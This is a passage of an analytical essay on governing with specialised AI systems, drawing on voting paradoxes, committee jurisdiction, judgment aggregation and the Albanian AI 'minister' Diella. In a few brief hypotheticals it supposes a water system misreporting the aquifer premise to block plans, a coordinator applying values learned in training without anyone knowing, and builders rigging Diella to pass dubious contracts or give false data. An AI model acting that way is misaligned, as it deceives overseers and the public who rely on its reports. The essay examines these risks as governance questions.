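The votes show only each member's first choice, so this package could still be many members' second choice. However, Brams and colleagues prove that voting on each question separately selects the package with the highest score when each ballot gives a package one point for every answer they share and subtracts one for every answer that differs. Here the unfunded package scores 3 and no other package scores more than 1. A member who voted for relief alone in effect gives the unfunded package a point, because it matches two of her three answers, even though she may well think it the worst of the eight. This scoring makes sense when the questions are independent, but not when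 a yes to one makes a yes to another unaffordable.

With only two yes-or-no questions, the winning package can't come last, but it can come third out of four. This happened in the US House of Representatives in 1993, when members passed both President Clinton's budget and the North American Free Trade Agreement. Brams and colleagues report that 18 per cent of members voted for both, 36 per cent for only the trade agreement and 32 per cent for only the budget.

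Their most dramatic example comes from Los Angeles County, where about 1.8 million people voted on 28 yes-or-no propositions in 1990 and no voter chose the winning answer to all 28. This is less surprising than it sounds, because there were about 268 million possible sets of answers. Three of the propositions, all about borrowing money for environmental projects, provide better evidence. Voters approved two and rejected the other, a combination that fewer than 6 per cent had chosen. About 26 per cent had voted for all three and 25 per cent against all three.

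Voting on whole packages would avoid the problem. Brams and colleagues suggest letting people approve as many packages as they like, or rank them. They admit that this becomes a burden with more than about eight packages, and ten linked yes-or-no questions would produce 1,024. An AI system could draw up a shorter list, but it would then have a lot of control over what the assembly could choose.

Specialised AI systems could produce the same unfunded package if each followed majority opinion in its own domain. The paradox concerns choices, but a group's judgements about facts can also be inconsistent, even when each member's judgements are consistent.

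### Committees with their own subjects

Legislatures nevertheless divide their work by subject, and political scientists have found an advantage in this beyond expertise. When a majority can change several policies at once, there is often no plan that another majority wouldn't vote to replace. Suppose three assembly members have these favourite plans, and each prefers whichever plan is closest to her favourite on a graph with irrigation on one axis and relief on the other:

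| Member | Irrigation | Relief |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4 | 18 |
| Ben | 10 | 2 |
| Carla | 18 | 8 |

The current plan is 10 units of irrigation and 8 of relief. Ben and Carla would vote to replace it with 12 and 6. Ana and Ben would then vote to replace that with 9 and 6, and Ana and Carla would vote to go back to 10 and 8. The assembly could repeat these three votes forever.

In 1979 the political scientist Kenneth Shepsle described how an institution's structure can stop this. Committees divide the labour, each committee has jurisdiction over certain subjects, and amendment rules limit what other members can change. If the assembly considers irrigation and relief separately, and nobody can add one to a bill about the other, the plan of 10 and 8 is stable, because Ana and Ben would vote against raising irrigation to 12 on its own, and Ana and Carla would vote against cutting relief to 6.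 Shepsle calls this a structure-induced equilibrium. *Bonding, Structure and the Stability of Political Parties* describes it as the best-known reply to theorems about the instability of majority rule in legislatures.

The main objection is that members can also change the structure. If Ben and Carla want 12 and 6, they can vote to merge the committees and then pass that combination. Riker (1982), in *Implications from the Disequilibrium of Majority Rule for the Study of Institutions*, calls institutions "congealed tastes" because people's preferences about rules depend partly on what those rules will produce. Defenders of the theory reply that changing the rules often requires more than a simple majority, and that members who try and fail risk punishment by those in charge. This reply is good for a legislature with strict procedures but much weaker for AI systems whose boundaries an administrator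 can edit, so an assembly that wants stable domains should make the mandates hard to change.

Stability can also preserve a bad result. Suppose the region already pumps water to thirsty crops, which is worth 8. If the water committee alone switches to conserving, the value falls to 0, and if the farming committee alone switches to dry crops, it falls to 3. Neither committee will switch alone, and the rule that prevents endless package deals also prevents them from switching together, although everyone would prefer that result, which is worth 10.

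### Ministers who control their departments

In many parliamentary countries, parties form a coalition and divide the ministries between them. Laver and Shepsle (1990) argue in *Coalitions and Cabinet Government* that a coalition's promises are credible only if they fit this division. In their model, ministers largely control policy in their own departments, so other politicians predict what the government will do by looking at who runs each ministry.

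If a Green Party runs the region's water ministry and a Farmers' Party runs agriculture, the Greens might conserve water while the Farmers support thirsty crops. Each party would be carrying out its own programme, but the region would get a payoff of 0. If a coalition had given agriculture to the Farmers, its promise to plant crops that need little water would be hard to believe.

Critics object that ministers have less freedom than the model assumes. Cabinets discuss important decisions together, and some coalitions place a junior minister from one party in a ministry run by another to monitor it. But parties would have little reason to do this if ministers had no discretion, so the practice partly supports the model. The political scientist Paul Warwick applied Laver and Shepsle's simulation method to the stability of governments and criticised their work. In *Understanding Government Survival*,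 Laver and Shepsle reply that the disagreement is partly about method, since Warwick favours empirical exploration and they favour analytical models. This difference in method doesn't settle how much ministers control.

Specialised AI systems may fit the model better than ministers do, because a system will usually pursue its stated objective regardless of cabinet politics. The assembly could therefore predict policy from the objectives it assigned. It would also have to check in advance that those objectives were compatible, since a system instructed only to maximise farm income won't moderate its policy to hold the coalition together.

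### Single-issue legislatures

In "Against Elections" (2014), the philosopher Alexander Guerrero proposes replacing an elected general legislature with many smaller ones, each responsible for a single issue such as agriculture or health. Each would have about 300 citizens, chosen by lottery for three-year terms, who would hear from experts before making law. Guerrero thinks ordinary people could learn enough about one issue to decide well, whereas nobody can master everything a general legislature handles. Voters also wouldn't have to choose one politician to represent them on dozens of unrelated questions.

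The obvious problem is trade-offs between issues. A water legislature and a farming legislature, with 600 people between them, could repeat the drought example. Each legislature also has a reason to ask for more money without seeing what the others need. Legislatures with linked issues could meet jointly, and a separate body could set their budgets. These are sensible repairs, but they move some of the hardest decisions to people who have to understand several issues at once. The budget body could decide a great deal about water policy by choosing how much to spend on it. Guerrero's argument about learning also applies less to AI, since one general model can contain a lot of information about both water and farming.

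### Who decides where a new issue belongs

Any division by subject needs someone to classify issues that don't fit. *The Nature of Congressional Committee Jurisdictions* (King, 1994) examines how the US Congress does this. Written rules list each committee's subjects, but they can't cover every issue. When a member introduces an ambiguous bill, unelected officials called parliamentarians have 24 hours to send it to a committee. They judge which subject carries the most weight in the bill, and their decision becomes a binding precedent for later bills on the same subject.

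A committee that gets a bill has a large say in what happens to it, so some committees employ staff known as "border cops" to protect their territory and look for more. Between 1935 and 1963, one official collection of precedents recorded an average of 18 new extensions of jurisdiction a year, which King considers an undercount. He concludes that formal reforms mostly record changes already made through bill referrals. *Intended Consequences* (Adler and Wilkerson, 2008) also examines whether committees acquire their subjects through informal turf wars or through reforms that the whole House adopts.

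In the drought region, farmers might start drilling private wells, which no system's mandate covers. If wells count as water supply, the water system might limit how much each farm can pump. If they count as farm equipment, the farming system might advise the worst-hit farms to drill deeper. If the budget system gets the issue first, it might propose a charge per litre. The classification could decide the policy even if none of the systems were biased, because each would be pursuing the purpose in its mandate.

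If one farming system controlled both irrigation and crops, which have the strongest link, it could decide on its own to save water and plant crops that need less of it. But this would separate irrigation from drinking water, even though households and farms use the same reservoirs. Drawing boundaries around the strongest links still leaves weaker links between domains, and which links are weak may change with the weather.

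An orchestrator that assigned cases to the region's systems would do much the same job as the parliamentarians, but perhaps thousands of times a day. If it relied on wording, it might send a farmer who asked about "irrigation equipment" to the farming system and a neighbour who asked about "groundwater extraction" to the water system. Applicants would soon learn which words sent their cases to the system they wanted, just as members of Congress draft bills with the referral rules in mind. Early mistakes could also become permanent if developers trained later versions of the orchestrator on its past assignments. The region could reduce these risks by publishing the reasons for each new classification and having the classification expire after a year unless someone with authority over the mandates renewed it.

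Congress can also send one bill to several committees. King reports that this happened to 15–20 per cent of House bills in the years before he wrote, but each committee normally worked only on the parts within its own subject. Sending the wells to both the water and farming systems in the same way would avoid a dispute over which system should handle them. It would also recreate the drought problem, because each system would choose its half of the policy while guessing at the other half, unless the region specified which should choose first.

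## Combining the findings of specialist systems into one decision

If the region sends the question of private wells to both the water and farming systems, it gets two sets of findings and must combine them into one decision. Voting on each finding separately can go wrong when the findings are connected, much as the assembly's votes on the levy, relief and tankers did.

### The discursive dilemma

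Suppose the region is considering a drought plan that would pay for new pumps and let farms draw extra groundwater. The assembly has ruled that the plan passes only if the aquifer (the layer of rock that holds the groundwater) and the budget can both bear it. All three systems judge both questions:

| System | Can the aquifer bear it? | Can the budget bear it? | Should the plan pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
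| Farming | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Water | Yes | No | No |
| Budget | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The systems find by two votes to one that the plan meets each condition, but reject it by the same margin. The majority's answers are therefore inconsistent, even though each system's own answers are consistent.

The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager noticed this problem in courts with several judges. A defendant might be liable only if there was a valid contract and he broke it. A majority of judges could accept each point while a different majority found him not liable. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) calls the general problem the discursive dilemma. In its most extreme example, three workers consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They agree that they should do so only if the danger is serious, the device works and they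 can afford the loss. Each worker doubts a different point, so each point has majority support although every worker opposes the sacrifice.

The votes don't have to take place on the same day. A party might promise in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence, then have to decide in September whether to cut other spending. Separate AI systems could lead a government into the same position over several months.

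Combining numerical estimates can cause a similar problem. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2026) describes three experts who estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its total output. Each expert's total is the product of their other two figures. The median estimates are €106,000 per worker and 26 million workers, which imply a total of €2,756 billion, but the median estimate of the total is €2,900 billion. The mean estimates are also inconsistent. The drought region would have the same problem if it separately averaged several estimates of farmland, water use per hectare and total water use.

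### What the impossibility theorem rules out

List and Pettit proved that many other voting methods share this problem. Their theorem covers any group of two or more members that judges at least two separate questions and also whether the answer to both is yes. Any method of turning the members' answers into group answers has the problem if it meets three conditions. The method must work for every combination of answers the members might give, provided each member's own answers are complete and consistent (universal domain). It must give the same result whichever members hold which views (anonymity). And the group's answer to each question must depend only on the members' answers to that question, in the same way for every question (systematicity).

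No method can meet all three conditions and always produce group answers that are complete and consistent and include everything that follows from them. A group that wants consistent answers must therefore relax at least one of the conditions, or accept answers that are sometimes incomplete or leave out some of what follows from them.

The group could give up universal domain if its members' views are similar enough. List found that majority voting gives consistent results when an odd number of members can be lined up so that, on every question, all those who say yes are on one side and all those who say no are on the other. The majority then always agrees with the member in the middle. Discussion might bring the members' views into this pattern.

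However, AI agents can come to agree because information was lost during their discussion. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) had a group of agents discuss cases that a language model judged correctly when it had the full context. The group's final judgment was wrong in 19.2 per cent of these cases. A region that encouraged its systems to agree would need to check that they had not lost relevant facts during the discussion.

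A group could also leave some questions unanswered. With three linked questions, it can avoid contradictions by accepting an answer only if more than two thirds of the members support it. In the region, all three systems would have to agree. They don't all agree on anything in the table, so the region would have no answer while its reservoirs continued to fall.

Giving up anonymity means letting someone's judgment count for more. List and Pettit suggest an authority who steps in only when the group's answers conflict, and members can appeal against the authority's decision. Teams of language models sometimes use an authority too. According to *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025), most teams combine their answers by majority vote, consensus or the decision of a judge. In *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (2026), the judge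 compares answers from one model playing different personas, so the answers may share blind spots.

The review also cites the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem that no method of combining people's rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions, and concludes that agents have no optimal way to decide. That conclusion is too strong when the agents are answering questions of fact, because a government can then prefer whichever procedure is right most often.

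### Letting specialists settle their own questions

The remaining condition, systematicity, is the easiest for a government with specialised systems to give up. The government can treat the aquifer and budget questions as premises and the plan as the conclusion. Under a premise-based procedure, the systems vote on the premises and the conclusion follows from the results, so the plan in the table passes. The plan fails under a conclusion-based procedure, in which the systems vote only on the plan itself.

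List's *Group knowledge and group rationality* describes a version for specialists called the distributed premise-based procedure. The group divides into smaller groups, and each votes only on the premise it specialises in. In the drought region, only the water system would vote on the aquifer question and only the budget system on the budget question. Both would vote yes, so the plan would pass.

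How this compares with a vote on the plan depends on how reliable the systems are. Suppose the plan is sound, and three unspecialised systems each judge each premise correctly 65 per cent of the time, independently of one another. A system approves the plan only if it gets both premises right, which it does 42 per cent of the time (0.65²). A majority of the three approves it only 38 per cent of the time, and adding more such systems makes approval less likely. Adding systems helps a sound plan only if each is right about each premise more than 71 per cent of the time, because each then approves the plan more than half the time (0.71² is about 0.5). If a separate specialist settles each premise and is right 80 per cent of the time, the plan passes 64 per cent of the time (0.8²).

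The vote on the plan is slightly better at stopping a bad one. If the region can afford the plan but the aquifer can't support it, the three unspecialised systems wrongly approve it 13 per cent of the time, compared with 16 per cent for the two specialists. The region could do better on both measures by having three independent specialists vote on each premise. They would approve the sound plan 80 per cent of the time and the bad one 9 per cent of the time.

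Dividing a group into specialists also reduces the number of votes on each question. List calculated that if 50 members, each right 60 per cent of the time, split into two groups, they need to be right only about 64 per cent of the time on their own premise to make up for this. If 52 members start at 75 per cent and split into four groups, they have to reach about 91 per cent. Dividing the questions is therefore less attractive when one general model already handles all of them well.

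Bovens and Rabinowicz compare the premise and conclusion votes in *Democracy and Argument*, assuming everyone votes on everything. The premise vote is more likely to reach the right answer for the right reasons. But a conclusion vote can be right more often overall if there are few voters, they aren't very competent and the conclusion is seldom true. Voters can more easily be right by mistake when the conclusion is false, since they can wrongly reject a true premise and still be right to reject the plan.

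That advantage can be misleading. Suppose three voters are each right about each premise 60 per cent of the time, and each premise is true in 20 per cent of cases. In Bovens and Rabinowicz's model, the conclusion vote is then right 88 per cent of the time and the premise vote 82 per cent. But a region that rejected every plan would be right 96 per cent of the time. A more useful measure is how often each procedure approves the rare sound plan, which is 42 per cent of the time for the premise vote and 30 per cent for the conclusion vote.

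Bovens and Rabinowicz also mention that voting on premises makes the reasons public, so people can challenge them. A farmer who learns only that the systems voted against her pumping plan doesn't know what to dispute, but if she learns that the region rejected it because of the aquifer, she can ask for a new measurement.

Someone still has to choose the premises, and that choice can determine the answer. If an official took the majority votes on the aquifer and the plan as settled, they would have to conclude that the budget couldn't cover the plan, although most of the systems think it can. List also points out in *Collective Wisdom* that members who oppose a conclusion have a reason to misreport their views on the premises. The danger is greater when one specialist controls a whole premise. If officials scored the water system only on groundwater levels, it could block every pumping plan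 by reporting that the aquifer couldn't bear it.

### When expert rights conflict with unanimity

Suppose the farming system, the only one that supports the plan, takes no part in the decision. The two remaining systems both reject the plan, the water system because of the budget and the budget system because of the aquifer. The distributed procedure still approves it, because each system accepts the premise in its own field.

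*A Liberal Paradox for Judgment Aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2007) shows that this conflict is general. In its example, half of a committee are experts on whether carbon dioxide emissions exceed a critical threshold, and the other half are experts on whether exceeding it would cause global warming. Each half accepts the claim in its own field and rejects the other claim. Everyone therefore denies that there will be warming, although the experts' two findings together imply it.

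Their theorem applies when every pair of questions constrain each other, even if only after the group has settled some of the others. In the drought example, once the systems have rejected the plan, they can't consistently say that both the aquifer and the budget can bear it. For such questions, no method can always produce consistent results while accepting every combination of complete and consistent individual answers, giving at least two members the final word on one question each, and respecting all unanimous answers. The name comes from the economist Amartya Sen, who found a similar conflict between individual rights and unanimous preferences in 1970. Herzberg (2017) found in *Respect for experts vs. respect for unanimity* that replacing yes-or-no answers with probabilities doesn't remove the problem.

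One way to resolve this conflict is for a system to defer to the others on their specialties. If the budget system adopted the water system's finding on the aquifer, it would support the plan, and the rejection would no longer be unanimous. Dietrich and List prove that the conflict is resolved if even one member defers to all the other experts in their fields.

A system could also give no opinion on matters outside its field or anything that depends on them. The water system would then report only on the aquifer, without judging the budget or the plan. Narrow mandates would make this easy, but they would also stop the farming system from pointing out mistakes in the water forecast. The region could let the farming system send objections to the water system, which would have to answer them but would still decide the forecast.

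If the systems dealt with unrelated questions, each could make the final decision on its question without conflict. This might work for one system handling passports and another handling rivers, but probably not for two systems dealing with the same drought.

Otherwise, the region has to decide whether expert findings or unanimous judgments take priority. It could also let an expert finding stand unless everyone rejects what follows from it. Dietrich and List say that on questions of fact, the choice should depend on which rule is right more often.

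Suppose each premise is as likely to be true as false before the two systems report, their errors are independent, and each is right 95 per cent of the time in its own field and 60 per cent outside it. After the reports described above, the chance that the aquifer can bear the plan is about 93 per cent, and the chance that the budget can is the same. The chance that both can is about 86 per cent, so the unanimous rejection is probably a mistake. But if the systems are right 90 per cent of the time outside their fields, the chance that both can falls to 46 per cent, and the region should take the rejection seriously. The region would have to test each system on the other's questions as well as its own to know which case applies.

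### How errors accumulate

Even very reliable specialists can produce an unreliable decision if it depends on many of them. Suppose a drought plan needs five independent findings, on the aquifer, the budget, crop prices, the supply of pumps and the law, and each is right 95 per cent of the time. The chance that all five are right is

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.77

An inspector who tested each system separately might approve them all, even though at least one finding would be wrong in 23 per cent of cases.

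A wrong finding does not always lead to a wrong decision. If the plan needs a yes on all five questions, a sound plan will fail 23 per cent of the time, but a plan that should fail on exactly one question will pass only about 4 per cent of the time (0.05 × 0.95⁴). The errors mostly lead the region to reject good plans. If any one of five flood sensors can trigger an evacuation, errors instead lead to needless evacuations. If each sensor gives a false alarm on 5 per cent of safe days, the region will evacuate people on 23 per cent of them.

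Using several systems in each domain reduces these errors. If three independent systems, each right 95 per cent of the time, vote on each question, the majority is right 99.3 per cent of the time, and the majorities in all five domains are right at once 96 per cent of the time. This takes fifteen systems instead of five, and much of the benefit would disappear if the systems tended to make the same errors.

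A region that can add only two systems should use them on its least reliable finding. Suppose the crop-price finding is right 80 per cent of the time and the other four are each right 95 per cent of the time, so that all five are right together 65 per cent of the time. Adding two equally reliable crop-price systems would raise this to 73 per cent, while adding two aquifer systems would raise it only to 68 per cent.

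### Separating facts from trade-offs

Extra systems can make a factual finding more reliable, but some disagreements aren't about facts. In *Collective Wisdom*, List discusses a debate in the French Constituent Assembly of 1789 over whether the legislature should have two chambers. The moderates wanted a stable regime and thought a second chamber would help. The radicals also wanted stability but thought a second chamber would undermine it. The reactionaries thought a second chamber would bring stability and opposed it for that reason. The Assembly voted directly on the second chamber and rejected it, although one majority wanted stability and a different majority thought a second chamber would provide it.

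An expert on constitutions might have been able to say whether a second chamber would stabilise the regime, but that expertise would not have shown whether the regime deserved to be stable. The distributed premise-based procedure could divide such questions, with specialists settling the facts and elected members settling the aims. Wong has a related purpose in *Reconciling Technocracy and Democracy*, using the theory of judgment aggregation to look for ways to combine expertise with democratic choice in environmental decisions.

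The facts and the aims aren't always easy to separate. Whether the aquifer can bear the plan depends partly on how much risk the town should take for the sake of the harvest. Suppose the water system estimates a 12 per cent chance that the water table will drop below the town's pumps. If it simply answers yes, it has decided for the town that this risk is acceptable. It should report the 12 per cent and let the assembly set the limit.

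Trade-offs between domains require a further judgment about what each outcome is worth. Suppose plan A leaves 30 million cubic metres of water in the river and gives farms $40 million in income, while plan B leaves 20 million cubic metres and gives farms $46 million. Plan A is better if a cubic metre of river water is worth more than 60 cents of farm income. The water system can estimate the volumes and the farming system can estimate the incomes, but neither system's expertise can determine what a cubic metre of river water is worth.

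The assembly could set a fixed weight, such as 80 cents per cubic metre of water, and have the systems apply it to every plan. The rule would be predictable and anyone could check the sums. But the same amount of water matters much more to fish in a nearly dry river than in a full one, so a weight chosen in a wet year could be badly wrong in a drought.

Weighted scores can also depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. In their 2026 paper, Dietrich and List point out that an average of experts' estimates of an earthquake's severity has no clear meaning if the choice between a linear and a logarithmic scale is arbitrary. Suppose one plan would kill 10 fish upstream and 1,000 downstream, while another would kill 200 in each place. The first plan has a higher average number of deaths but a lower average score on a logarithmic scale, where each tenfold increase in deaths adds one point. Someone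 has to decide which scale reflects what matters about the river.

Bargaining would avoid the need for an agreed weight. The water system could negotiate for the river and the farming system for the farms, but the result would depend on what happened if they failed to agree. Suppose there are 100 units of water to divide, and without a deal the farms get 60 and the river gets 20. If the systems split the remaining 20 equally, the farms get 70 and the river gets 30. If the river instead gets 60 without a deal and the farms get 20, the same rule gives the river 70. Whoever decides what happens without a deal therefore largely decides the trade-off. The two systems could also agree on a deal that harms someone who isn't represented, such as a village downstream.

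A general coordinating system could compare whole plans and detect effects that the specialists missed. It might estimate a value for river water from the assembly's past decisions, but if these all date from wet years, they are little guide to the water's value in a drought. It might also rely on a value it had learned in training, without anyone knowing. *The Deliberative Illusion* gives some reason to worry about this, since it found that groups of agents often drifted toward positions the underlying model already favoured.

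The coordinating system would be safer if it described the disagreement instead of settling it. Gudiño-Rosero explores a similar role, in which a language model collects the positions of agents representing individual lawmakers and identifies where they agree and disagree. Each agent keeps to the vote its lawmaker cast. In the drought region, the coordinating system could report that plan A is better above 60 cents per cubic metre and plan B is better below that, and leave the choice to the assembly.

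Elected members have the authority to make that choice, but they can be slow and inconsistent. They might protect one river at a cost of $2 per cubic metre and let another run dry to save 20 cents per cubic metre. A coordinating system could show them the price implied by each decision, although they might have good reasons for treating the rivers differently. Members also can't vote on every day's water releases, but they could set a price for ordinary cases. They could require the systems to refer a decision back to them when a river falls below an agreed level, or when a small change in the price would change which plan is better.

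## Who assigns the tasks and who answers for the results

An assembly that sets a price for river water and leaves the daily releases to the water system is choosing an aim and delegating the means. In *The Rule of the Many* (1996), the political philosopher Thomas Christiano argues that democracies should divide their work in roughly this way, with citizens choosing the aims of their society and legislators, officials and experts working out how to achieve them. Most citizens can't learn enough economics to design a tax system, but they can decide how much inequality they will accept. On this view, they still govern themselves as long as the experts pursue the aims that the citizens chose.

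### When the choice of means involves values

This division is hard to maintain when the choice of means decides who bears the losses. Suppose the assembly wants farms to use 10 million cubic metres less water with the smallest possible loss of farm income. The farming system finds two options. Cutting every farm's supply by a fifth would cost $12 million in income, while cutting off water to the 40 smallest farms, which have old and leaky sprinklers, would cost $9 million. The system recommends the second option because it better serves the stated aim, though 40 families could lose their livelihoods.

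A defender of Christiano could reply that the assembly left out one of its aims, that nobody should be ruined. That seems right, but the assembly discovered this aim only by looking at the means, and nobody can list every objectionable result in advance. A human expert might have known without being told that the assembly would object. A general AI model might have learned this in training too, but it would then be applying a value that nobody in the assembly had voted on. The division works better if systems have to return to the assembly whenever the choice of means changes who loses.

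Citizens also need a way to know whether the experts are pursuing the right aims. In a 2012 essay, Christiano suggests that overlapping understanding is part of the answer. A minister's adviser may know enough economics to question an economist, and the minister may know enough to question the adviser. If AI systems replace the people in the middle of this chain, the minister may receive a recommendation that nobody nearby can question.

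### Letting AI choose the aims

Some people would let AI choose the aims as well. Lechterman mentions a chatbot called Alisa that challenged Vladimir Putin for the Russian presidency in 2018, and a similar project in New Zealand called SAM. He objects that answering voters' questions is a small part of an elected politician's job, which also includes negotiating compromises, managing staff, sitting on committees and meeting people to find out what is wrong. But he accepts that a more advanced AI agent might do all this.

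His doubts about replacing votes with data don't depend on how capable AI is. People's online behaviour may reveal their vices better than their values, and some of what they want is hateful or ignorant. In the drought region, household water records would show that people like long showers, but not whether they would take shorter ones to save the river.

Many philosophers defend democracy because it treats citizens as equals, and Lechterman thinks even this defence may fail against a sufficiently good AI ruler. A dictator lives among us and expects privileges, while the AI wouldn't be a member of society. But the people who owned the computers, wrote the objectives and could switch the system off would be members of society, with far more power than anyone else.

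In *AI Governance and the Institutional Division of Labor*, Lechterman also describes a disagreement about where principles of justice should apply. Some people want AI models and their developers to promote equality directly, or want developers to build public input into training. The traditional view in political philosophy is that justice applies to a society's main institutions, and to AI only through them. On that view, a company that builds its own idea of justice into a model may be taking over a public responsibility.

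The traditional view seems more persuasive for AI in government. If relief payments should favour tenant farmers, the assembly should write that into the farming system's mandate, where voters can see it and object. But every model acquires some values in training, so the region would also have to test whether those values interfere with the mandate.

### How work shapes what voters understand

Voters can object to a mandate only if they understand what it will do. *The Division of Understanding* (Bonomi, 2026) models people as learning about policy through their jobs. It starts from Adam Smith, who praised the division of labour but feared that someone who performed a few narrow operations all day might become "incapable of judging the great and extensive interests of his country".

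In the model, production requires knowledge from several domains, and each worker has the same fixed amount of knowledge to spread among them. The work consists of carrying out tasks and fitting them together. Work that combines more domains takes more labour, so firms want specialists to do as much as possible. But specialists can work separately only after a coordinator has dealt with how their tasks affect each other. Bonomi proves that the organisation needing the least labour is a hierarchy in which each layer covers one domain fewer than the layer above.

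Suppose the economy needs equal amounts of knowledge about water, farming and finance. A unit of work takes 1 unit of labour if it involves one domain, 1.5 if it involves two and 2 if it involves all three. In the most efficient organisation, 48 per cent of workers know one domain, 36 per cent know two and 16 per cent know all three.

These workers are also the voters. Bonomi measures how well a voter understands a policy issue by

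b = min(sₖ/uₖ) / ℓᵣ

Here uₖ is domain k's share of the knowledge the issue requires, sₖ is the share of the voter's knowledge that is in that domain, and ℓᵣ is the labour of combining the r required domains. The minimum runs over the domains the issue requires, so knowing a lot about water can't make up for knowing nothing about finance. On an issue that requires all three domains equally, a voter who knows all three scores 1/2 and everyone else scores 0, which makes the average 0.08. On an issue about water alone, the water specialists score 1 and the other specialists score 0. Their average is 1/3, the same as for people who know all three domains, so broad knowledge helps only with issues that cross domains.

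In the election, two candidates who care only about winning decide how much effort to put into designing good policies. Voters all want the same results, but the less they understand, the more often they misjudge which candidate has the better plan. If one candidate puts in twice as much effort as the other, a voter with a score of 1 supports her 67 per cent of the time, a voter with a score of 1/2 does so 59 per cent of the time, and a voter with a score of 0 might as well toss a coin. Candidates therefore work harder when voters' average understanding, B, is higher. Their effort is B^ε, where ε lies between 0 and 1 and measures how strongly effort responds. Social welfare is

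W = Y + log Y + ε log B

where Y is output. The first term is private income, the second is the value of the public budget and the third is the value of spending it well.

Firms and workers have no reason to take B into account, because no single firm or worker can change an election. Competition therefore produces the organisation with the highest output, and Bonomi's main result is that this organisation can be too specialised. Suppose every policy issue requires all three domains and ε is 1/2. If people who know all three domains did one-fifth of the work that two-domain coordinators do now, output would fall by 2.3 per cent. But the share of the electorate who know all three domains would rise from 16 to 25 per cent, average understanding from 0.08 to 0.125, and candidates would put in 25 per cent more effort. In this example, Bonomi's condition for over-specialisation holds whenever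 ε exceeds about 0.06.

The results change when candidates can direct spending to particular groups. Candidates then spend more on the groups whose votes respond most to policy, which are the groups that understand policy best. Giving well-informed people extra votes would improve policy but could make spending more unequal. Well-informed groups may even refuse to share an analysis when sharing it takes no money or effort, because better-informed rivals would attract more of the spending. Under these conditions, teaching specialists about other domains can be better than giving them broader jobs.

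The evidence that jobs affect political knowledge is modest. In a Dutch survey, people answered an average of 49 per cent of questions about family policy correctly. They did 1.6 percentage points better when a question was closer to their occupational knowledge by one standard deviation, a measure of how much people typically vary. In a European Central Bank survey, people who supervised a team scored 2.6 points higher on questions about inflation and the bank's role, as did people who contributed to strategy. Bonomi warns that neither result establishes cause and effect or tests the part of the model about elections.

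### When AI takes over the coordinating

Bonomi then adds AI, which firms use wherever it frees the most human labour. The displaced workers find other jobs, and their knowledge changes to suit those jobs. Suppose AI frees 12 per cent of the labour in the three-domain example by replacing either specialists or people who coordinate all three domains.

| | Output | Workers who know all three domains | Average understanding |
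|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 16% | 0.080 |
| AI replaces specialists | 114 | 18% | 0.091 |
| AI replaces the broadest coordinators | 114 | 5% | 0.023 |

Output rises by the same amount whether AI replaces the coordinators or automates the narrow work. But if AI replaces the coordinators and ε is 1/2, candidates put in about 47 per cent less effort, and public services get worse although the economy is larger. Firms will replace the coordinators if that frees even slightly more labour. Bonomi proves that when the difference in labour saved is small enough, society would be better off if firms automated the narrow work instead.

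This result gives some support to specialised AI with human coordinators, and counts against using an orchestrator instead. But the model describes a whole workforce, and a few officials in a regional government are too small a share of the voters to affect the average. The more immediate risk is that if an orchestrator replaces the officials who used to explain how water, farming and the budget fit together, assembly members lose the people Christiano relied on to question the experts.

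The model also leaves out the possibility that voters learn about policy from AI. A farmer who knows nothing about public finance can ask a chatbot how a new water levy would affect the budget. If the answers are good, her understanding of policy depends less on her job, though she may not be able to tell when an answer is wrong.

### Albania's AI minister

The best-known test of who answers for a political AI system is in Albania. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama announced that an AI system, Diella, would manage and award all public tenders and make them entirely free of corruption. According to Reporter.gr, the government gave no details about human oversight. Diella had started that January as a virtual assistant on the government's online services portal. According to government figures in JavaNews' *Padia e PD kundër ministres Diella, Gjykata Kushtetuese tërhiqet për vendim*,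 it had recorded 972,000 interactions by September, and 36,000 documents carried its digital seal. These figures show that many people used it for paperwork, but they don't measure how it handles tenders.

Diella's role in procurement seems to be much smaller than Rama's announcement suggested. MIR Online's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?* notes that procurement would not be left to Diella alone. *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, a notice from MIA, the government's information agency, reports that the economy minister later spoke of bringing AI into procurement by the following autumn, which implies that the promised change had not yet happened.

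The presidential decrees that appointed the government made Rama responsible for setting up and running Diella. Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to annul those provisions. The court rejected the request on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons on 9 November. Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) reports that the judges described Diella as a platform that serves as a tool for processing procurement data and has no legal personality or capacity to act independently. They said that using AI cannot create, extend, transfer or replace a public power, and that responsibility always stays with the official or body that the law gives that power. They also called for human oversight and a way to suspend a system if someone may have tampered with its data.

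These principles are sensible, but the court did not decide the case on its merits. It found that the decrees were not general rules it could review, and that the members of parliament had no standing to bring a dispute about powers, so its remarks on AI may carry less weight in a later case. Two judges dissented, according to 24 Ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”* (2026). They argued that a minister must be a natural person who bears political and legal responsibility, and that presenting Diella as a minister was more than a matter of image.

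Other safeguards were weak when the experiment began. Two Albanian civil society groups, KShH and SCiDEV (2025), found that the country's guidance on AI was not binding and provided no mechanisms for oversight or responsibility. The government has drafted a law, *Projektligj për inteligjencën artificiale* (Këshilli i Ministrave), modelled on the European Union's AI Act.

In December 2025 the head and deputy head of the state agency that built Diella were placed under house arrest. Prosecutors suspected them of rigging tenders, taking bribes and laundering money, but had not formally charged them by late January 2026, according to the news site Holod, which cited *The New York Times*. The legal scholar Andi Hoxhaj asked whether Diella's makers could have set it up to let dubious contracts through or to give the government false data. Nobody has shown that they did, but the case illustrates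 that even an AI system with no interests of its own may depend on people who have them.

Rama has also announced a second system, Gjoni, which would join Diella in procurement. He promises in Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* that people with concerns will be able to check the process by hand. In the remarks quoted there, he does not explain how the two systems would share information or what would happen if they disagreed.

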